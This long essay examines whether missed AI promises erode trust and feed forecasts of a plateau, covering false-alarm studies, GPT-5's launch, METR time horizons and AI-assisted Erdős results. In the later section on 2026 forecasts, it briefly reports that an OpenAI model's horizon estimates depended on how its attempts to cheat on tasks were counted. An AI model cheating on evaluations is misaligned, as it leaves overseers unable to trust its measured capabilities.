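In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) conducted 804 telephone interviews with households soon after 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes, and asked what people had actually done. They estimated that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 per cent lower in counties where the false-alarm ratio was ten points higher.

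Yet the people they interviewed had hardly noticed the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, though most of the areas had a false-alarm ratio above 50 per cent. The actual ratio didn't predict people's ratings, and the ratings didn't predict what people had done. It is hard to see how people could lose trust because of errors they haven't noticed. With only 17 counties in the sample, some other difference between them might explain the result.

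A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in twelve south-eastern states and matched their answers to their counties' warning records. On average, about 87 per cent of the warnings in a participant's county had been false alarms, but participants put the figure at 39 per cent. The actual rate did not predict whether people had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who go to the trouble of sheltering are more likely to remember false alarms.

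Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react after a false alarm. About 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess them, though people can be wrong about their own future behaviour. When a tornado failed to arrive, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, which suggests one reason they tolerate false alarms. Someone who has invested in a promised technology feels no relief when it fails to arrive, so a missed promise may well reduce trust more than a false warning does.

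Research on hurricanes is divided too. LeClerc cites an analysis of field data in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate again, but also a study in which earlier false alarms contributed to residents' decisions to stay. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier work that found no cry-wolf effect for hurricanes or floods.

The cry-wolf effect appears most reliably in the laboratory, where people see every result and are penalized for their mistakes. It is weaker or absent in several field studies, where most people have only a vague idea of how often the warnings were wrong. Studies of advisers suggest that this difference in knowledge matters a great deal.

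### When confidence backfires

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants made a guess, read an adviser's estimate and could then revise their guess. They believed the adviser had seen a full-length picture, but the researchers had invented the advisers. Some advisers gave their estimates with about 95 per cent confidence and others with about 30 per cent, and each group included some who were consistently right and others who were consistently wrong.

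In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Among advisers who had been wrong, they rated the confident ones lower than the unsure ones, at 2.23 out of 5 against 2.84. Among advisers who had been right, they rated the confident ones higher, at 4.00 against 3.67. Confidence therefore increased both the benefit of being right and the penalty for being wrong, as long as people could see the results.

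A second study, with 377 people, varied how easily they could find out whether an adviser had been right. One group was told free of charge after each photograph, and again gave the lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Another group, which never found out, rated confident advisers above unsure ones, at 3.54 against 3.20, whether or not the advice was good. On average, people in this group moved their own estimates 93 per cent of the way towards a confident adviser's and 60 per cent towards an unsure one's.

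The third group could buy the same information for one lottery ticket per photograph, half the most they could earn on it. An adviser's confidence no longer significantly affected how they rated the adviser, but they still moved their answers 77 per cent of the way towards confident advisers and only 54 per cent towards unsure ones. Only 35 per cent of people with a confident adviser ever bought the information, compared with 53 per cent of those with an unsure one.

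These results suggest that surveys of trust may not show whose advice people follow. Confident advisers got lower ratings from people who received no feedback than from people who had seen such advisers be right, but both groups followed the advice equally closely. Someone who tells a pollster that technology executives aren't very credible may still plan a career around what they say.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that confident speakers give listeners a reason to believe them by putting their own reputations at risk, and so lose trust if the message is false. In their experiments, people who got the same advice from a confident and an unconfident sender tended to follow the confident one, but trusted the unconfident one more after learning that the advice was bad. When advice proved wrong, senders whom people had followed for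 their confidence also lost more trust than those followed for their competence.

Later research suggests that listeners care about a speaker's evidence as well as whether the claim turns out to be true. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) describes a witness who confidently identifies the wrong car passenger because the real one has an identical twin. Another witness names the right passenger, but camera footage shows that he could not have seen the man's face. In the paper's experiments, people forgave a confident speaker who was wrong but had strong evidence, and lost trust in one who was right but had only weak evidence.

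If listeners judge AI companies in the same way, an overpromise can damage a booster's reputation even if it comes true, and a missed date need not if the forecast was reasonable at the time. Research that LeClerc cites suggests that drivers also tolerate false alarms from a warning system better when they can tell what caused them. But people outside an AI company rarely know what evidence its executives had seen when they made a forecast, so they may have to judge it by the result alone.

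### How a booster keeps an audience

Suppose one confident adviser and one unsure adviser are both always wrong, 100 people hear each of them, and everyone who checks an adviser stops listening. If people check as often as they did when Sah and colleagues charged for feedback, the confident adviser keeps 65 listeners and the unsure one keeps 47. In this case, confidence helps even an adviser who is never right, because fewer people check and discover the mistakes. The real participants were more forgiving, and those who paid to check an inaccurate adviser still moved halfway towards the advice.

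An AI promise is usually harder to check than an estimate of someone's weight. A listener has to remember the exact wording and wait for the date, and by then the booster has often announced a new one. Anyone who wasn't keeping track hears only a confident new forecast. These listeners resemble the group that got no feedback, in which advisers gained from confidence and lost nothing by being wrong.

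When other people check a claim and publish the result, everyone else can learn it with almost no effort. Outsiders did this for Reflection 70B, and newspapers regularly compare Elon Musk's new dates with his old ones. Based on the experiments, his forecasts should have lost credibility among people who read those comparisons, but little among followers who never see them.

How well the press does this job probably depends on whom reporters talk to. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American newspapers mostly wrote about AI cautiously, but were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Quantum computing also comes with large promises and distant dates. Wang and Xu (2025), in *This Emerging Technology is Revolutionary!*, analysed 192 online stories about quantum science from major American outlets and judged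 only about 16 per cent to be exaggerated. But close to 70 per cent did not mention that the science was uncertain.

Research funders may not be much better than newspaper readers at checking whether promises were kept, though they should have more reason to. Sobkowicz (2026) argues in *Below the Surface* that nearly all publicly funded research projects end with a report of success, because the researcher, the university and the funding agency all benefit from one. When he asked agencies how many projects had failed to reach their promised breakthroughs, they said either that none had or that they did not provide such information. His evidence is partly anecdotal and covers science in general. If his argument applies to AI, a researcher could overpromise in a grant proposal with little risk that anyone would record the failure.

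### Hype and trust in AI scientists

The closest experiment on AI itself is the preprint *The hype effect* (2025), in which 622 people in the United States each watched one of ten news videos about self-driving cars or finance. The videos differed in how much they exaggerated, whether they showed good or bad outcomes, and what their source appeared to be. Participants then rated the credibility of scientists, journalists and the news source.

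Exaggeration had little direct effect on how credible people found the scientists. Anxiety mattered more, since people who felt more anxious after watching the videos gave lower ratings to scientists, journalists and sources. With only about 62 people per video, the experiment could have missed a small effect of hype. The result suggests that hype alone does scientists little immediate harm, but participants never learned whether the exaggerated claims came true, so the experiment didn't test what happens when promised results fail to appear.

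Opinion surveys show that Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Between 2023 and 2025, national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults rated climate scientists, AI scientists and scientists in general on 13 items. AI scientists had the lowest ratings overall. The table gives some of the average scores from February 2025, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is more favourable.

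| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |

Walter and colleagues identify unintended consequences as the main reason for AI scientists' low ratings. AI scientists got their lowest score on that item in both 2024 and 2025, and it also showed their largest gap with climate scientists. In 2025, though, they trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness and personal benefit than on unintended consequences. Political ideology accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of AI scientists that year, against 17 per cent for scientists in general.

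None of the 13 items is about missed promises, and the answers give some reason to doubt that they are the main cause. If people had concluded that AI scientists can't deliver what they announce, the gap should be largest for competence, but it is among the smaller ones. A fear of unintended consequences also fits badly with a belief that AI is stalling, because people who expect the technology to cause serious trouble presumably think it is powerful. The low score for trustworthiness could reflect broken promises, but it could equally reflect worries about jobs, privacy or the companies that employ the scientists.

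The public's ratings of AI scientists did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025, although Devin's misleading video, the Reflection 70B scores and Tesla's remotely operated robots all came to light in that period. Most respondents had probably never heard of Reflection 70B, so this is weak evidence that such episodes do no damage. It does suggest that the episodes hadn't made a strong enough impression on the public to lower its opinion of the field.

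The surveys also bear on whether distrust could slow research by reducing its funding. In 2025, people who thought AI science was beneficial were more likely to support federal funding for it, and this link was about twice as strong as the one between support for funding and seeing the scientists as credible. If these links are causal, a field could lose some credibility and keep most of its public support, as long as people still found its products useful. But a survey can't establish causation, and the public does not decide on grants.

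### From a missed promise to a forecast of a stall

The weather and adviser experiments support one part of the cry-wolf account, that people trust a source less after it proves wrong, as long as they can see the results. *The hype effect* measures how people react to exaggeration before any result is known, the Annenberg surveys measure general opinions of AI scientists, and AAA's surveys measure drivers' fear of self-driving cars. None of these studies tracks whether people come to believe in a plateau after an AI promise is missed. Wang and Xu cite earlier work for the possibility that hype erodes trust in science when results lag, but they did not test it.

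The step from distrust to a stall forecast is also the least certain. A student who gave up on the salting program could still go back to the temperature forecast and judge the chance of frost separately. Someone who stops believing Musk can likewise look at test results or try a new model, and may conclude that AI is improving quickly. Distrust leads to a stall forecast only if people have no other source of information, or if they treat the booster's failure as evidence about the technology.

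Researchers could test this step fairly cheaply. Shortly before an AI forecast falls due, they could ask people how likely it is to come true and how fast they expect AI to improve. If the forecast failed, they would tell one group that it came from a company selling AI and another that it came from an independent forecaster, then ask both about AI progress again. Both groups would have the same evidence about the technology, so if the first became more convinced than the second that progress was ending, distrust of the company would be the likely reason.

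## How GPT-5's launch made a plateau seem likely

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 is the most complete example of disappointment leading to a stall forecast. OpenAI had led people to expect a leap, users could test the model within hours, and within days journalists were asking whether AI had stopped improving. Some critics also had technical evidence that did not depend on OpenAI's promises, and the best of it predated the launch.

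### The Death Star and the PhD

GPT-4 impressed people so much in March 2023 that Microsoft researchers titled a paper about it "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Many people, apparently including Sam Altman, expected the next numbered model to make a similar jump. In his New Yorker column *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport cites reports that Altman told staff in spring 2024 that a model code-named Orion would be significantly better than GPT-4. By autumn it was clear that Orion had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI kept the name GPT-5 for a later model.

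Before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in Star Wars. The post got almost six million views, according to Marcus's *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. At the launch event, Altman said that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4o perhaps to a college student, whereas GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Claiming expertise "in anything" was an overpromise, because a foolish answer in any field was enough to refute it.

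Users soon found errors in GPT-5's answers. The model mislabelled a map of the United States, and CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that it still made up information and struggled with basic mathematics and spelling. Part of the trouble was that GPT-5 was several models under one name, and a program called a router chose which of them would answer. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation. GPT-5 came top of the testing company Artificial Analysis's ranking at its highest effort setting, but ranked below GPT-4.1, an older model, at its lowest. Two people could therefore test GPT-5 on the same day and honestly report opposite results.

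OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning. Some 3,000 people signed a petition to bring one back, and the company agreed. Many signers missed the older model's personality, which is a fair complaint about a product but has little to do with how capable GPT-5 was.

On the betting site Polymarket, the chance that OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75 to 14 per cent within an hour. Marcus cites this as a sign of how far OpenAI's reputation had fallen, and it was. But some company has to have the best model, so these bettors were shifting their confidence from OpenAI to a rival rather than betting on a stall.

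### What the critics' forecasts rested on

Marcus gave his assessment within days of the launch. Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that GPT-5's modest gains suggested progress was slowing. Newport's column and a long Financial Times article, *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025), appeared the week after the launch. All four pieces combined two kinds of argument in different proportions.

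| Critic | Argument from promises and expectations | Technical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Altman's claims about AGI; AI agents and driverless cars that fell short | Models fail on problems unlike their training data; GPT-5 did worse than a rival on one reasoning test |
| Newport | Two years of being told that the next model would be a great leap | Weak returns from larger training runs; narrow gains from post-training |
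| Wilkins | Very little | Smaller gains on two benchmarks than GPT-4 had made |
| Heikkilä and colleagues | Expectations that supported OpenAI's $500 billion valuation; users' disappointment | Limited supplies of training data and computing power |

Marcus's technical argument is about distribution shift, a difference between the examples a model learned from and the problems it later meets. If a model trained on puzzles of up to five steps has learned the rule, a ten-step puzzle takes more work but no new knowledge, whereas a model that has learned patterns typical of short puzzles may fail completely. Marcus had shown in 1998 that the neural networks of the time failed in this way. In the week of the launch, researchers at Arizona State University reported that language models' step-by-step reasoning also broke down outside the range of their training. Newport also cited an Apple study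 in which reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity.

None of this depends on anything Altman said, but it doesn't support a stall forecast by itself. If the weakness has lasted since 1998, it was present throughout the rapid progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It may limit what such models can ever do and still be a poor guide to how fast they will improve at everything else. Marcus partly acknowledged this when he described a "wall" as real progress on some dimensions and none on others, though most readers don't take the word to mean that.

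Newport's evidence bears more directly on the pace of progress. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing used to train it. If that power is 0.05, close to the figure they reported, a hundred times the computing lowers the error by only about a fifth (100^(−0.05) is 0.79), so only enormous increases in computing could produce another leap. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about a hundred times as much computing for the first stage of training as the model before, and that GPT-5 had not. Marcus told the Financial Times that GPT-5 was the "central icon" of scaling and "it didn't work", but if Pandey is right, GPT-5 was hardly a test of scaling.

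Orion was a better test, and so was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained on 100,000 advanced chips. That was many times the computing that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, yet Grok 3 did not clearly beat its competitors. These are good reasons to think that returns from larger training runs had weakened, but they were public months before August 2025. The launch drew attention to them without adding new evidence on this point. Newport writes that people in the industry had voiced such doubts in November 2024, but that AI executives' rhetoric had largely drowned them out.

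After the launch, Newport writes, it was harder to take bombastic predictions at face value, and the views of critics like Marcus "seem increasingly moderate". Marcus had not changed his views, but they gained credibility as Altman's lost it, as the cry-wolf account predicts. Marcus deserved part of that gain, because two weeks earlier he had predicted that GPT-5 would have the same faults as its predecessors. But the added credibility also spread to economic forecasts, which a chatbot's errors on a map barely test. Newport asked three sceptics about AI's effect on the economy. Ed Zitron, a technology analyst, expected a $50 billion market, and Marcus thought it might reach $100 billion.

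Newport used both kinds of argument within a few minutes in *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI*, an interview for the American public radio station NSPR two weeks after the launch. He said that GPT-5 was not the transformative technology "we had been promised" and that progress had fallen off the old curve and become much flatter. He then called forecasts of mass unemployment within five years unrealistic, because AI agents were too unreliable and the industry had no way to fix that soon.

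The Financial Times article contains more doubt about a stall than its title suggests. Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, told the newspaper that language models trained only on text were reaching diminishing returns, but that AI trained on video and other data was "definitely not hitting a ceiling". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the mood to the end of the expert-systems boom, when investors all pulled out at once. He was warning about a loss of investment, which can happen whether or not the technology is improving. Altman said chatbots were "not going to get much better" but that the models behind them were still improving rapidly. Sayash Kapoor, whose team at Princeton tested GPT-5 on tasks from coding to customer service, found it consistently average among leading models, though cheap and fast.

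A few writers took OpenAI's business decisions as evidence of a technical limit. *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*, an article from the University of Edinburgh, suggested that building a router "may well be an admission" that language models could not improve much further. Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model but had too few chips for enough customers to use it. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but a company with hundreds of millions of users and too few chips would want a router whether or not its models could still improve much.

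### Compared with what?

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to these articles in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. He argued that people were comparing GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas in 2023 they had compared GPT-4 with technology from 2020 and 2022. On one composite of benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69, and at least 136 newer models had overtaken GPT-4. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names, such as o1 and o3. Lovely thought the name GPT-5 would have seemed better deserved if OpenAI had given it to one of those models.

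The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar case in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. In January 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a panic because its low reported cost and attractive app made it seem better than it was. Mowshowitz thought a botched launch and an overblown name had made GPT-5 seem worse than it was. He conceded that OpenAI had overhyped the model and that the step from o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

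Lovely asked Wilkins which benchmarks showed a slowdown, and Wilkins named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86, while GPT-5 gained only a few points more. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three scores were 0, 67 and 93.4 per cent. But a model that starts at 86 per cent can gain at most 14 points, so another jump of 42 was impossible. On the programming test, GPT-4 made a third as many mistakes as GPT-3, and GPT-5 made a fifth as many as GPT-4, which is a larger proportional drop.

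Lovely's reply also has a weakness, because a comparison with GPT-4 would not reveal a stall if progress had been fast until early 2025 and then stopped. The critics were right to look at recent models as well, but they needed a measure on which scores could still rise.

### Nine seconds to two hours

The measure that Lovely preferred was METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

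1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 per cent.

For GPT-5, *h* was 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that its horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025). These figures make *b* about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 a 98 per cent chance of completing a one-minute task and about a 26 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

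| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50 per cent success | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | 4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 |

The horizon grew about 33-fold over the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 27-fold over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the multiples at 36 and 25. On either set of numbers, the horizon doubled every six to seven months in both periods. Lovely read the smaller second multiple as a relative slowdown, but it is smaller because the second period was shorter.

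The same measure can be used to check for a more recent stall. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months before GPT-5, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. The increase to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes implies a doubling about every six and a half months, close to the long-run rate. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

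Like Newport, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt was disappointed, but he did not become pessimistic. He had seen good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then. When they didn't, he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in the past but had involved no very large jumps. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reached much the same view in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, where he called the model incremental, on trend and disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations.

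### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR times people who know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, could do in two hours. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. The horizon also doesn't measure most of what GPT-5's users complained about, such as maps, tone and invented facts.

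On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing every task. A user whose work was like the tasks it always failed would have found it useless however often they tried.

The scale has a flaw that supports the critics' case. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was 5 minutes, so more than half of the doublings between it and GPT-5 fell in the easy range. GPT-5's real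 advantage over GPT-4 was probably smaller than a factor of 27 suggests.

The overall growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

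### Newspapers, officials and the light bulb

The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to focus on AI's applications rather than on abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. After Brundage complained publicly, the paper restored the sentence but, according to Lovely, did not mention the change in a correction. Lovely suspected the paper had chosen its story first and fitted the evidence to it. One shortened quotation is weak evidence for that, especially since the article also included LeCun's and Altman's remarks about continuing progress.

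Critics of AI coverage more often accuse newspapers of spreading hype. Vicsek and colleagues tested this on 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Most of the articles used neither the language of hype nor that of disappointment, but disappointment was more common than hype. Over half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Grand claims usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 per cent of the articles and the reverse was true in 37 per cent, so the papers weren't hostile. Of the articles that quoted only interested parties, 71 per cent were mainly positive, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted none.

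The study covers the year before ChatGPT, so it can't show how newspapers treated GPT-5. At the end of June 2022, the Wall Street Journal wrote that hype about AI "doesn't always match reality", and ChatGPT appeared five months later. The newspaper may well have been right to criticize exaggerated claims, but its sober tone was no guide to how fast the technology was about to change. Vicsek and colleagues also suggest that articles about AI's present limits can leave readers assuming that the future will be much the same. Such readers would expect a plateau even if no one had forecast one.

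Joshua Rothman, whose New Yorker column Newport wrote that week, has pointed out that anti-hype is a reaction to boosterism and can also mislead people. His example is Thomas Edison's light bulb, which worked by the end of 1879, when hardly any homes had electricity. Someone tired of the publicity could truthfully have said that the bulb had changed almost nothing, but would have been badly wrong to expect that to last.

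The idea that GPT-5 had failed spread quickly in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, said that many people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen next. With no evidence of their own, they could easily judge all of AI by OpenAI's embarrassment. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of catastrophic job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Soon afterwards, Trump made a deal that let the chip-maker Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. The Financial Times and Lovely linked the policy change to the belief that AI was slowing down.

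Mowshowitz agreed that a false impression of GPT-5 could lead to bad decisions but doubted that it had caused this one. Sacks had been saying the same thing since he joined the administration, which had agreed to a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates before GPT-5 was released. The launch probably gave officials a convenient argument for what they already wanted to do, as Lighthill's report may have done for Britain's research council in 1973.

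### The forecasts in December 2026

The plateau did not come. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements in November 2026, based on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is over 17 times GPT-5's horizon, though the comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since 2025 and long horizons are hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested another OpenAI model in June, its estimates of the model's horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

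Progress has been much less impressive on tasks that cannot be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. The six included the two strongest on Epoch AI's index, but none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

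Companies' internal figures show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about real work by their own staff. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a serious objection to reading METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers. But OpenAI's internal horizon still grew between June and October, though much more slowly than the projections, so the gap isn't evidence of a stall.

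In 2025 Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say that the year's new models were much more useful than the previous year's, whatever the benchmarks showed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has since compared two later models on actual work. In this small pilot, people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The newer model was more useful on this task as well as better on benchmarks, but the pilot tested only one programming task, so the result may not apply to other jobs.

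Newport's forecasts have a mixed record so far. He expected steady but gradual advances. Progress in programming and mathematics has been faster than that. He also expected programming and academic work to change dramatically, and that is happening. He claimed that the industry had no route to reliable agents. Within months this was wrong for programming, where such agents soon became a large business, but it is still true of much office work. His forecast about unemployment runs to 2030.

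Marcus has softened his position somewhat. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results. Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system behind them could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or could have no use outside mathematics, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. The next month, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a special-purpose success that did not carry over to much else. He argued that the proof had depended on an exceptional mathematician's guidance and on software that checks every step, which fields such as medicine and business don't have.

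METR's and Epoch AI's results give him some support on that point. But in 2025 he had said that language models inherently fail on problems unlike those in their training. His main objection now is that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where software can't check the answers. This claim is narrower and easier to test, because it will look wrong if models start passing the tasks that METR's and Epoch AI's staff judge themselves.

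## AI mathematics from a retracted claim to accepted proofs

Two months after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. He marked a problem "open" if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

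Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood a post by his colleague Mark Sellke about the published solutions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that OpenAI's staff had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". The Decoder pointed out that another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had also written "found solutions" although he knew what the model had done. The phrase can mean either locating published solutions or working them out.

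The search was still useful. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and an answer to one of his questions may be in an obscure article that a keyword search would miss because it uses different terms. The mathematician Terence Tao thought such literature searches were the most immediate use for AI in mathematics. Weil would have been right to announce that GPT-5 had found ten forgotten solutions.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the blunder the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier." She wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own. But Weil said he had misread a colleague's post. That is evidence of carelessness at OpenAI but not about whether GPT-5 could solve such problems, so readers who had believed Weil should have gone back to what they thought before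 his post.

### The first real solutions

Two amateurs soon made the same kind of mistake. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted a proof for Erdős Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

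By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto used another AI tool to verify the proof's logic. That kind of check would not have exposed Weil's mistake, because a solution that has already been published can also pass it. Only a literature search can show whether a proof is new.

Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using its Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found old solutions to nine more. Most of its results were therefore like GPT-5's in October, which were existing solutions and not the new ones Weil had claimed. In May a separate DeepMind team reported that its best system had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

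In February, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions from leading experts. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five were probably correct, but experts had found an error in one it had been confident about. Several others were still under review.

### Points one unit apart

The conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026 concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946. Among *n* points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

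A grid can do better if "one unit" is a longer distance within it. Suppose neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart. A point then has four others one unit away along its row and column, and eight more that it reaches by going three steps in one direction and four in the other. That makes 12 neighbours, or about 6*n* pairs. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows roughly as

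*n*^(1 + *C* ÷ log log *n*),

where *C* is a constant. The part of the exponent above 1 shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement.

OpenAI's model found arrangements in which that part stays above a fixed positive number, however large *n* becomes. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified proof in which the number is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, soon raised the number to 0.014. Even then, the new arrangements beat the grid only when *n* is enormous, so nobody could have discovered the counterexample by drawing dots. If *C* were 0.1, a value invented for illustration, *n* would need about 550 digits.

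The model's method came from number theory. Mathematicians can treat grid points as a kind of whole number that factors into primes, and the factors determine how often each distance occurs. Erdős used more and more primes within one such number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used a series of increasingly complicated number systems. Bloom thought people had missed this because finding it required both knowing the right specialised theory and spending a long time trying to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed.

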